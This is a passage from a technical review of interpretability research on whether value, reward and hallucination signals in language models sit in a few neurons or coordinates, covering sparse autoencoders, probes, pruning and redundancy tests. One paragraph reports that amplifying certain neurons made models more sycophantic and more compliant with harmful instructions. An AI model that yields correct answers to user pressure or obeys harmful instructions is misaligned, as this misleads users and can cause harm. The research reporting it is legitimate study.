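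The experiments by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah and by de Varda and colleagues suggest that training makes some coordinates unusual even though the architecture does not, so Xu and colleagues' claim could still be true. But an unusual coordinate need not encode value. The architecture gives a reason to expect individual MLP neurons to be meaningful but no such reason for coordinates, so the case for coordinates has to rest on measurements.

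### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on a finished model's hidden states. Its *encoder* turns a hidden state h into a vector z of feature activations, usually a longer one, and its *decoder* rebuilds the hidden state from them:

z = ReLU(Eh + e)

ĥ = Dz + d

Each column of the matrix D is the direction in which one feature pushes the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a *sparsity penalty*, the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant β:

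‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σ zᵢ

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the hidden state perfectly with activations of 3 and 4 on the first two features, for a penalty of 7β, or with an activation of 5 on the third alone, for a penalty of 5β. Training favours the second solution, which has only one active feature. Instead of using a penalty, some newer SAEs keep the K largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero.

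A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels, so its features are not trained to track value or TD error. A feature that tracks either one anyway is better evidence about the model than a probe trained to predict it. But an SAE may lack such a feature if value accounts for so little of the hidden state that leaving it out hardly affects the reconstruction.

Each SAE feature activation is a weighted sum of all the coordinates followed by ReLU, so it is itself a dense readout. In the earlier example of a weak signal in each of 4,096 coordinates, a single SAE feature could sum these signals and do about as well as the dense probe. The signal would then be captured by one feature even though it is spread across 4,096 coordinates.

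### Features that track TD errors in games

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B while it played simple games described in its prompt. In the Two-Step Task, the model chooses Left or Right, sees an apple or an orange, chooses again and receives points. The prompt lists the earlier rounds, so the model can learn which choices earn points even though its weights don't change. Llama 3 70B played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds, and did much better than chance, while the 8-billion-parameter version did not.

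To know what the TD error should be at each step, the researchers ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Q-learning, on the same choices. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action it computes

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the actions available there. It then adds a fraction of δ to Q(s, a). For example, if Left has an estimate of 4, gives no immediate reward and leads to a state whose best action has an estimate of 6, then with γ = 0.99 the TD error is 0.99 × 6 − 4 = 1.94. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate for Left is about 4.19. Q-learning also predicted the model's actual choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards, and much better than a rule that repeats past actions.

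Demircan and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the output of each of the model's 80 layers. They included games in which the rewards or the effects of the actions changed halfway, since these changes produce large TD errors. One feature in the SAE for layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning algorithm's TD error, and its activation jumped when the rules changed. That correlation corresponds to about a third of the variance, so the feature is far from an exact copy of the TD error.

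They then tested whether the model uses the feature. Before each choice, they replaced the hidden state after layer 34 with the SAE's reconstruction, with this one feature set to zero. The model earned significantly fewer points, and its choices fitted Q-learning less well. Zeroing the feature least correlated with TD error did not worsen the fit, so imperfect reconstruction alone doesn't explain that result. However, this control is fairly weak, because a feature unrelated to TD error may matter little for the game at all.

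The second task was to predict the moves of a Q-learning agent on a 5 × 5 grid. Llama predicted the same moves less well when the prompt gave random rewards, so it was using the rewards and not just continuing a familiar sequence. This time the researchers zeroed four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. This made the model's predictions much worse, while zeroing control features from the same layers had very little effect.

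The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 words, each of which could be followed by only four others, and had to predict the next word. TD learning can also estimate how often each word will appear later, and the best-matching features had an average correlation of 0.60 with the resulting TD errors, but only 0.18 with a simpler measure of how surprising each word was. Setting the best feature in layer 64 to zero reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3%, close to the achievable maximum of 25%, to 18.9%. The correlation with TD errors recovered quickly in later layers, so the layer-64 feature was apparently not the only source of this information.

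Similar correlations appeared in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, although neither played the Two-Step Task as well as Llama. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that some language models represent something like a TD error. Xu and colleagues also look for coordinates that predict TD errors, but in mathematical solutions, where the error is a different quantity. In the games, the prompt includes the rewards and the Q-learning algorithm defines the error. A mathematical solution has no intermediate rewards, and the TD error is a change in the model's own chance of reaching a correct answer. The SAEs were also specific to each task, so the results don't show that one feature would track TD errors in all three tasks.

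They also do not show that features are better than coordinates. Demircan and colleagues chose SAEs partly because some of the model's 8,192 coordinates would look good by chance if they tested each one. Their SAEs had at most a few dozen active features per layer. That is a sensible reason to start with features, but we do not know how well the best coordinate would have matched.

### A reward score from SAE features

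SAE features can also form part of a reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe a system called SARM, which they built from Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained an SAE on hidden states from the middle layer, using only the last token of each sentence on the theory that it reflects the sentence as a whole. They then removed all later layers and computed the score of a response from the feature activations zᵢ at its last token:

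r = Σ wᵢzᵢ

The weights wᵢ come from training on about 80,000 pairs of responses. In each pair, people preferred one response to the other, and training increases the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Training also adjusts the layers below the SAE but keeps the SAE's encoder fixed.

This formula splits each score into contributions from individual features. If a response activates one feature at 10 with a weight of 0.02 and another at 5 with a weight of −0.01, they contribute +0.2 and −0.05. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the features from examples of text that activates them. One feature with a positive weight responded to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. Developers can also change a weight by hand. When the researchers did this for a group of safety-related features, scores on the target dataset shifted substantially,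 while scores on the original data changed little. The researchers also report better performance than conventional reward models.

SARM is sparse in a different sense from a probe on a few coordinates. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the SAE has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 (0.3%) are active for any one response. But different responses activate different features, and the score has a weight for every feature. Xu and colleagues select one small set of coordinates and use it for every input. SARM's reward score could therefore depend on thousands of features overall, even though SARM succeeds with few active at a time. The score also measures human preference, so a feature for programming may have a positive weight because people like technical answers, whether or not they are right.

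### SAE features against ordinary probes

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe on a few of them should need less data than a dense probe and make fewer mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with hidden states from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. One task was close to final correctness because it paired science questions with right and wrong answers, though the model had not produced these answers.

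To build each SAE probe, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression (a linear probe that outputs a probability) on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the full hidden state, including logistic regression and multi-layer networks.

With so many methods, some SAE probe would come out ahead on some tasks by luck. To avoid counting such wins, Kantamneni and colleagues chose probes as a practitioner would. On each task, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, the second procedure should give higher test AUCs.

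It did not. With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder:

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
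| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on eight tasks | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

A feature for the phrase "living room" illustrates the last result. It detected English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The researchers checked 15 other languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French, although its label was "mentions of living rooms". A readout that depends on a few units can fail badly when one of them has a narrower meaning than it seemed to.

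SAE probes did better when they used all the tokens of a text instead of only the last. On 60 tasks, taking each feature's maximum over the text raised their share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the dense probes still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a dense probe that learns a score and a weight for each token, much as SWIFT does, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

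One result favours sparse readouts. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On the corrected labels, a single SAE feature, a 128-feature probe and logistic regression on the hidden state had about the same accuracy. But on the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single feature did best and logistic regression worst, probably because a dense probe has enough weights to learn some of the errors. The same could happen with rewards, since a model sometimes reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

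Based on these experiments, the dense readout is the sensible default for prediction. SAE features are about the best case for a sparse readout because they are trained to be sparse, yet larger sets of them still predicted better. The results don't rule out a sparse value signal, which may be easier to isolate than an average concept among the 113. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't test probes on selected coordinates, but they consider it unlikely that individual coordinates are special, and they found that taking each coordinate's maximum over a text worked poorly.

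### MLP neurons as units of computation

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because they believed that a model's own neurons were too tangled to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for *circuits*, small sets of units that are enough to produce a certain behaviour. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is".

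To test a circuit, they overwrote every unit outside it with that unit's average activation. They then measured m, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, and computed the circuit's *faithfulness*:

(m with only the circuit intact − m with everything overwritten) / (m of the full model − m with everything overwritten)

If m is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything overwritten and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.9. The second measure, *completeness*, uses the same formula but overwrites the circuit and leaves everything else intact. It should be near 0. A value well above 0 would mean that units outside the circuit can also perform the task, which a probe's AUC can't show.

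Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of MLP neurons with circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP's output, the vector that the MLP adds to the hidden state. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. The researchers suggest, as in the rotation argument, that this is because each neuron has its own nonlinearity and the output coordinates do not. The MLP's output is only one part of the hidden state, but this comparison is the most direct evidence here that the choice of units can make the same computation look sparse or dense.

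At first, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than MLP neurons, but the difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues used a better method to choose units. The standard method, Integrated Gradients, estimates a unit's importance by changing its activation in small steps and averaging the effect on m. They replaced it with RelP, which calculates importance using linear approximations of the model's nonlinear operations. About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons that the model computes for each token then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The final tests used the original model, so the approximations can't have inflated the result.

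MLP neurons also have a practical advantage over SAE features. An SAE never reconstructs the hidden state exactly, so a circuit of SAE features may need to include the reconstruction error as an extra unit that nobody can interpret. Neurons are part of the model itself, so using them introduces no reconstruction error.

A second experiment studied two-step reasoning with questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the researchers found 257 important neurons and sorted 23 with clear descriptions into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

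Neither task involves reward. Agreement depends on one grammatical property, whether a word is singular or plural. The value of a half-finished proof may depend on many properties of the problem and the argument, so a circuit for value could be much larger.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a few MLP neurons can show that a model's answer to a factual question is a hallucination, meaning plausible but false. This property is much closer to reward. They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly every time. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contained the actual answer, leaving out phrases such as "The answer is".

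For each neuron j, they calculated its contribution to the output of its feed-forward block:

cⱼ = |aⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖ / ‖y‖

Here aⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼ is its output weights and y is the whole output of the block. A neuron with an activation of 2 and output weights of length 1.5, in a block whose output has length 30, has a contribution of 0.1. Under this measure, a large activation counts for little if the neuron's output weights are tiny.

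Gao and colleagues averaged the contributions over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the tokens of wrong answers from everything else, including the surrounding words in the same responses. They used an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and drives most of them to exactly zero. They called the neurons that kept positive weights H-Neurons. They chose the penalty's strength based on both the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with these neurons suppressed.

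The table shows the accuracy of classifiers that use H-Neurons, with the accuracy for an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets. In the first two datasets, half the test answers were wrong, so guessing would give 50%. The last column is for questions about things that don't exist, where any confident answer is a hallucination.

| Model | Selected per 100,000 neurons | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedicine) | Invented things |
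|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

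The selected neurons clearly predict errors, in most cases even on kinds of question that were not in the classifier's training data. Gao and colleagues' percentages are smaller than Xu and colleagues' because Gao and colleagues counted neurons across all layers, while Xu and colleagues counted coordinates in a single hidden state. In Gemma-3-4B, 10 per 100,000 is about 35 neurons, close to the 41 coordinates that make up 1% of a hidden state with 4,096 entries.

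The figures in brackets suggest instead that the signal is widespread. In Llama-3.3-70B, roughly two dozen neurons chosen at random predicted errors on TriviaQA with 68.4% accuracy. If almost any handful of neurons contains some of the signal, the selected neurons are better samples of it rather than its only location. A comparison with random neurons also can't show how much accuracy a dense readout would add.

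Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of H-Neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant. They more often accepted false premises, followed misleading text, gave up correct answers when a user objected and obeyed harmful instructions. Compliance rose by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit of the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, though it sometimes fell as the factor increased. The researchers conclude that H-Neurons represent a general tendency to comply. If so, the classifier detects wrong answers through the model's tendency to answer regardless, which is different from an estimate of value.

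Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B with somewhat different labels. Nine neurons detected wrong TriviaQA answers with an AUC of 0.81, and eight neurons reached 0.97 on BioASQ. Intervening on the neurons had much weaker effects. Setting the nine neurons to zero reduced the share of correct TriviaQA answers from 49.6% to 47.2%. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero reduced it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have come from disturbing the model at all. Doubling the nine neurons also reduced the share, to 49.0%. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out general damage to the model's abilities. They also found that most of the selected neurons had close substitutes among the neurons the classifier did not select.

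The signal may also differ between kinds of error. *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, a 2026 paper on invented references, uses the same measure of contribution but selects separate neurons for each field of a citation, because its probes detected a different signal in each.

Even a reliable set of H-Neurons would not justify reading only a few hidden-state coordinates, because a single neuron can change all of them. Likewise, a single direction in the hidden state need not correspond to a few predictive neurons, because it can be the sum of small contributions from many neurons in many layers, none of which predicts much alone. Arora and colleagues compare coordinates, neurons and SAE features within one model. This would be the right design for settling which units suit value, but so far they have applied it only to verb agreement.

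## Whether surviving pruning shows that the signal is sparse

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward information in hidden states "is concentrated in a sparse set of neurons". Their main evidence comes from pruning a two-layer probe trained on the whole hidden state. They rank the coordinates by the total size of the probe's weights on them, remove the lowest-ranked ones and leave the remaining weights unchanged. The AUC hardly changes, even when they remove 99% of the coordinates. The other 1% therefore predicts success about as well as the whole state. But concentration also implies that the discarded 99% contains little of the signal, which pruning alone doesn't test.

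They also give two theoretical reasons, as motivation rather than proof, to expect the signal to be concentrated in a few neurons. One is that a single number is enough to predict a yes-or-no reward. The other is that networks tend to represent important, frequently active features in dedicated neurons.

### One number can depend on every coordinate

The single number is the log-likelihood ratio introduced earlier, which for a hidden state h is

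Λ(h) = log [p(h | r = 1) / p(h | r = 0)]

If a share π of all answers is correct, Bayes' rule gives the probability of success as

P(r = 1 | h) = σ(Λ(h) + log[π / (1 − π)])

where σ is the squashing function. With π = 0.5 and Λ = log 3, for example, the probability is 0.75. Two hidden states with the same Λ have the same probability of success, so once Λ is known, nothing else in the hidden state helps to predict r. This part of the argument is correct.

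However, the argument doesn't limit how many coordinates go into Λ. Suppose that each coordinate varies independently with variance b, and is higher by m on average before correct answers. Then

Λ(h) = (m/b) Σ (hᵢ − cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the midpoint between the two averages of coordinate i. Λ is one number, but every coordinate has the same weight in it, and discarding any of them loses information. A coordinate can even matter without being informative by itself. If one coordinate contains a signal plus noise and another contains only the same noise, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, although the second alone predicts nothing.

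*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a number of this kind in a real model, Qwen3-8B. The number is the hidden state's position along one direction, and it distinguishes text before a scenario's criterion is met from text after. On 25 criteria not used to find the direction, the AUC was at least 0.95. As with the LCD, the AUC doesn't show how many coordinates the direction involves.

### What superposition theory predicts

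The second reason comes from the theory of superposition. In this theory, a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active on most inputs, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

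Value resembles the frequently active features, because every question has some probability of success. Its importance is less clear, because importance in the toy networks is a feature's weight in the training loss, and language models are not usually trained to estimate value. Such an estimate might still help the model, for example in deciding whether to check a step.

Even if value is important enough, the theory predicts only that it will have its own direction, which may use more than one coordinate. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but so are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which each use both coordinates. Nothing in the toy networks favors the first pair, since their nonlinearity acts on the recovered features and not on the two stored numbers. Elhage and colleagues call a representation "basis-aligned" if each feature occupies a single coordinate, and "partially basis-aligned"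 if each feature uses only a few. They regard both as possible only with a privileged basis, and they list the transformer's hidden state among the representations without one. They also warn that it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

Later theory, as *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises it, gives the argument mixed support. Scherlis and colleagues found that when capacity is limited, the best allocation tends to have less important features share units, which fits the idea that important features have their own. But Lecomte and colleagues showed that units can come to respond to several unrelated features even when the network has enough capacity to separate them.

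Superposition theory therefore gives a reason to expect a linear probe on the whole hidden state to work. Expecting a sparse readout to work also requires assuming that the value direction lines up with a few coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah later found that training produces unusual coordinates, so this alignment is possible, but measurements are needed to show whether it holds for value.

### How redundancy can produce a flat pruning curve

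Pruning can leave the AUC unchanged even when every coordinate carries the signal. Suppose that coordinate i has the value

hᵢ = m·r + u + vᵢ

where r is 1 before a correct answer and 0 before an incorrect one. The term u is noise that all coordinates share, with variance a, and vᵢ is noise private to coordinate i, with variance b. The shared noise might be a mistaken impression that a question is easy, which affects every coordinate in the same way.

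Since the coordinates are interchangeable, the best linear probe on k of them takes their average. Averaging has no effect on m or u, but it divides the variance of the private noise by k. The average scores of correct and incorrect answers then differ by

d = m / √(a + b/k)

standard deviations. The difference between the scores of a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one has mean m and variance 2(a + b/k), so if the noise is normally distributed,

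AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As k grows, b/k shrinks towards zero but a stays the same. If the shared noise is substantial, a few coordinates are therefore nearly as good as all of them.

Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the models Xu and colleagues tested, has 3,584 coordinates per layer, so 1% is about 36. The table gives the expected AUC of probes trained on three parts of the hidden state if a probe on the whole state has an AUC of 0.75, which corresponds to d = 0.95.

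| Where the signal is | Best 36 coordinates | Random 36 coordinates | All except the best 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, with private noise only | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Everywhere, with equal shared and private noise | 0.747 | 0.747 | 0.75 |
| In 36 coordinates only | 0.75 | about 0.51 | 0.50 |

In the last row, a random set of 36 coordinates contains on average 36 × 36/3,584 = 0.36 coordinates that matter, and about 70% of such sets contain none. The figure of 0.51 assumes private noise, but with equal shared and private noise it would be about 0.56, because a single good coordinate would then be more informative.

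A flat pruning curve rules out the first row, where keeping 1% of the coordinates would reduce the AUC almost to chance, but it doesn't distinguish the second row from the third. In the second row, almost any other 36 coordinates would work as well as the 36 that survive pruning, and even one coordinate would have an AUC of 0.68.

In an intermediate case, where the private noise has 100 times the variance of the shared noise, a single coordinate has an AUC of only 0.53, but 36 coordinates reach 0.64 and 360 reach 0.73. The pruning curve would look flat down to about a tenth of the coordinates and then fall. Real coordinates are unlikely to be equally good, so a selected set could do better than a random one even when every coordinate carries the signal.

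### Testing random sets of the same size

To distinguish redundancy from concentration, researchers can train a new probe on 36 randomly chosen coordinates, measure its AUC on held-out questions, and repeat this many times with new random choices. They need to retrain because the original probe's weights were fitted to the whole state. If they only deleted the other inputs, the AUC might fall even though the remaining coordinates still contained the information. Xu and colleagues left the weights unchanged, which makes their result for the selected coordinates more impressive but would make a comparison with random ones unfair.

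Xu and colleagues do not report an AUC curve for random sets with retrained probes, but they do use random coordinates as a baseline for the overlap between selected sets and for the effect of zeroing activations. The sets selected on different datasets overlap far more than random sets would, which suggests that the coordinates aren't interchangeable, since a choice among identical copies would be arbitrary. But a coordinate might be selected repeatedly because it is a slightly cleaner copy of a signal that thousands of others also carry.

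The random-set test would need more data than the pruning curves. Xu and colleagues hold out 100 of the 500 problems in MATH500, a selection from the MATH benchmark. If 75 of the 100 answers are correct, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gap between 0.747 and 0.64 is only about two standard errors. Comparing probes on the same questions and averaging over several data splits both reduce the error.

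### Redundancy in other networks

Such tests have a longer history in image models. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, took the second-to-last layer of networks trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs and trained linear probes on random subsets of its units. They separate two properties. Redundancy means that part of a layer performs as well as the whole, and diffusion means that many different random parts do. Their measure for a network g and a task T is

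DR = 1 − f/N

where N is the number of units in the layer and f is the smallest number of randomly chosen units that keeps, on average, a chosen share δ of the full layer's accuracy. With δ = 0.9, the share of units needed was as follows.

| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (a transformer) | 384 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
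| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

Nanda and colleagues drew five random sets of units at each size, and in ResNet50 the accuracy varied little between them. They found that a sufficiently large random set of k units performs about as well as the first k principal components. So a few directions contain most of the useful variation, and each is spread across many units. Redundancy also increased with the width of the layer, but training methods meant to reduce correlations between units had surprisingly little effect on it.

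These results make redundancy a serious alternative explanation for a flat curve, but they don't show that a random 1% would be enough. The smallest share in the table is 5%, and one ResNet50 layer needed 10% of its units for one task and 80% for another. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes may need more units. Correctness has only two classes, so it might need fewer, but experiments on image categories can't settle that.

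In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues studied BERT and XLNet, two early transformers that each have 13 layers of 768 coordinates, counting the embedding layer. They grouped coordinates whose activations were strongly correlated, kept one random member of each group and trained new classifiers on the coordinates they kept. This removed 85% of BERT's coordinates and 92% of XLNet's without reducing average accuracy. Since the grouping used no task labels and the choice within each group was random, this is good evidence that transformer coordinates contain copies of the same information.

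Some of these copies, however, were in different layers. About 95% of the groups contained coordinates from a single layer or from adjacent ones. Adjacent layers in a transformer are expected to overlap because each layer adds to the running total from the layer before. The 85% figure therefore overstates the redundancy within one layer, which is the relevant kind for a pruned probe on a single hidden state.

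In a second experiment, Dalvi and colleagues ranked coordinates by the weights of a linear classifier, much as Xu and colleagues rank them by the weights of a probe. They looked for the smallest top-ranked set that kept 97% of the full accuracy. Of BERT's 9,984 coordinates, 10 were enough to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, 30 to judge the sentiment of film reviews, 290 to label each word's part of speech, and 320 to judge whether one sentence implies another.

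Reward is therefore not the only signal that can be read from fewer than 1% of the coordinates, and surviving heavy pruning is weak evidence for a dedicated reward subsystem. However, Dalvi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the sentence-level tasks first, which may have concentrated the information. They also count a coordinate as redundant if it is merely irrelevant to the task. Their small sets, like the pruned value probes, could therefore be sufficient either because many coordinates carry copies of the same information or because the information is concentrated in a few.

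Gao and colleagues' experiment with MLP neurons is the closest published comparison for correctness in large language models. On TriviaQA, random neurons beat guessing by, on average, a little over 40% of the margin that the selected neurons did. If hidden-state coordinates behaved the same way, selection would help, but much of the signal would also be found outside the selected set.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a more exhaustive test, which measures changes in the model's output instead of a probe's accuracy. The researchers studied six MLP neurons involved in using "an" before a vowel. In the layers containing them, they switched off all other MLP neurons except some that are always active, then tried all 64 combinations of the six. They measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's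 next-token probabilities are unchanged. It was 4.56 with none of the six neurons on, 0.68 with only the most important one on and 0.06 with all six on. When the most important neuron was off, some of the others could make up for it. The researchers call this "redundant voting" and found that its strength varied between groups of neurons.

A single neuron can therefore be nearly sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. A pruning curve would show that the neuron is nearly sufficient, but not that it is unnecessary. There are about 69 billion combinations of 36 coordinates, too many to test, but a random sample would give a good estimate of how far the coordinates can replace one another.

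A quicker check is to measure how strongly each unit correlates with the signal and look for outliers. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports this check for models that generate protein sequences and sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. In both models tested, the correlations with repetition centred near zero with no isolated high values, and the researchers conclude that the pattern is distributed. This is reasonable evidence against one or two dominant units, but weaker evidence against a group of 36, since each could have a modest correlation and still contribute to an accurate probe.

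### Removing the selected coordinates

The complementary test is to discard the selected 36 coordinates and train a new probe on the other 3,548. Retraining is again essential, because the original probe had its largest weights on the discarded coordinates. The AUC should fall sharply if the signal is concentrated in those 36, but if the signal is redundant, the AUC should barely change, as in the last column of the first table. Xu and colleagues do not report this test either.

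Researchers could also repeat the procedure, removing the best 36 of the remaining coordinates each time until the AUC falls. The number of rounds would roughly equal the number of separate sets that can each predict success. Elazar and colleagues similarly removed directions repeatedly, but removing a direction that spans the whole state can't show which coordinates matter.

The AUC of the remaining coordinates would probably not fall all the way to 0.5, even if the model did have a few specialised value coordinates. Properties of a question such as its length and topic also help to predict success, as prompt length did for programming tasks, and the hidden state is likely to represent them across many coordinates. It is therefore fairer to compare the remaining coordinates' AUC with the AUC that such properties achieve by themselves. If the two were about equal, and the selected coordinates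 did clearly better, there would be a fairly strong case that the signal is concentrated in a few coordinates.

Randomly rotating the hidden state, a control de Varda and colleagues used in their comparison of models, would test whether the original coordinates matter. In the redundant case with equal shared and private noise, 36 of the rotated coordinates would still give an AUC of about 0.75. If the signal were in only 36 of the original coordinates, and all coordinates were equally noisy, the rotation would spread it over all 3,584, and even the best 36 rotated coordinates would give an AUC of only about 0.58. A pruning curve that stayed flat after rotation would therefore be evidence that the signal is easy to read from almost any small set of coordinates, not that the model keeps it in particular ones.

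## Whether selection finds the right units, and the same ones twice

A layer of Qwen-2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates, and there are about 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 36 of them. That is too many to test, so every practical method uses a shortcut. Many sets may predict well, so even a poor shortcut can find one that does. But Xu and colleagues call the coordinates that survive pruning "value neurons", which implies that these particular coordinates are special. The name is justified only if the selection method finds the most informative coordinates, and finds mostly the same ones when someone repeats the procedure.

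### Methods for choosing a few units

Xu and colleagues take their ranking from a trained probe. In its first layer, coordinate j has a weight Wₖⱼ for each intermediate unit k, and its score is the sum of their absolute values, known as the L1 norm:

nⱼ = Σₖ |Wₖⱼ|

A coordinate with weights 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 has a score of 0.8. One training run is enough to rank every coordinate.

Other methods need no trained probe. Gurnee and colleagues list two that score each unit directly from the data. The difference of class means is the gap between a unit's average activation in the two classes, here correct and incorrect answers. Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the label, in bits:

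I(hⱼ; r) = Σ p(hⱼ, r) log₂ [p(hⱼ, r) / (p(hⱼ) p(r))]

Suppose half of all answers are correct, and a unit's activation is high before 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. Its mutual information with correctness is 0.28 bits, where 1 bit would mean perfect prediction. Suppose another unit has middling activations before correct answers, and very high or very low ones, equally often, before incorrect answers. The difference between its class means is zero, but its mutual information with correctness is 1 bit. Unlike a linear probe, a two-layer probe could use this unit.

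Selecting units by their individual scores can pick the same information twice. Suppose units A and A′ are near-copies with an AUC of 0.70 each, and B is independent of them with an AUC of 0.68. The top two scores belong to A and A′, which together still give an AUC of about 0.70, whereas A and B would give 0.76.

L1-penalised regression, which Gao and colleagues used to find H-Neurons, considers all units together but chooses arbitrarily among identical ones. If two identical units need a total weight of 1, the L1 penalty is the same for weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). An elastic net adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so identical units share the weight. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) uses an elastic net to get this sharing, because neurons work in groups. With this method, interjections depended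 on only a few neurons, while some other word classes involved many.

Gurnee and colleagues add two methods. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe, keeps the units with the largest weights, retrains on those alone, and repeats with fewer units each time. Retraining allows the weights of the remaining units to adjust for the loss of the discarded ones, which Xu and colleagues' single ranking does not. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of k units exactly, using a cutting-plane algorithm that tightens a bound on how well any such set could do until the best set found so far reaches that bound. This is feasible only for small k. Both methods begin with a shortlist of the units with the largest differences of means, so the exact search guarantees the best set only within that shortlist. The shortlist would exclude a unit that helps only in combination with another, like the noise-only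 coordinate in the earlier example.

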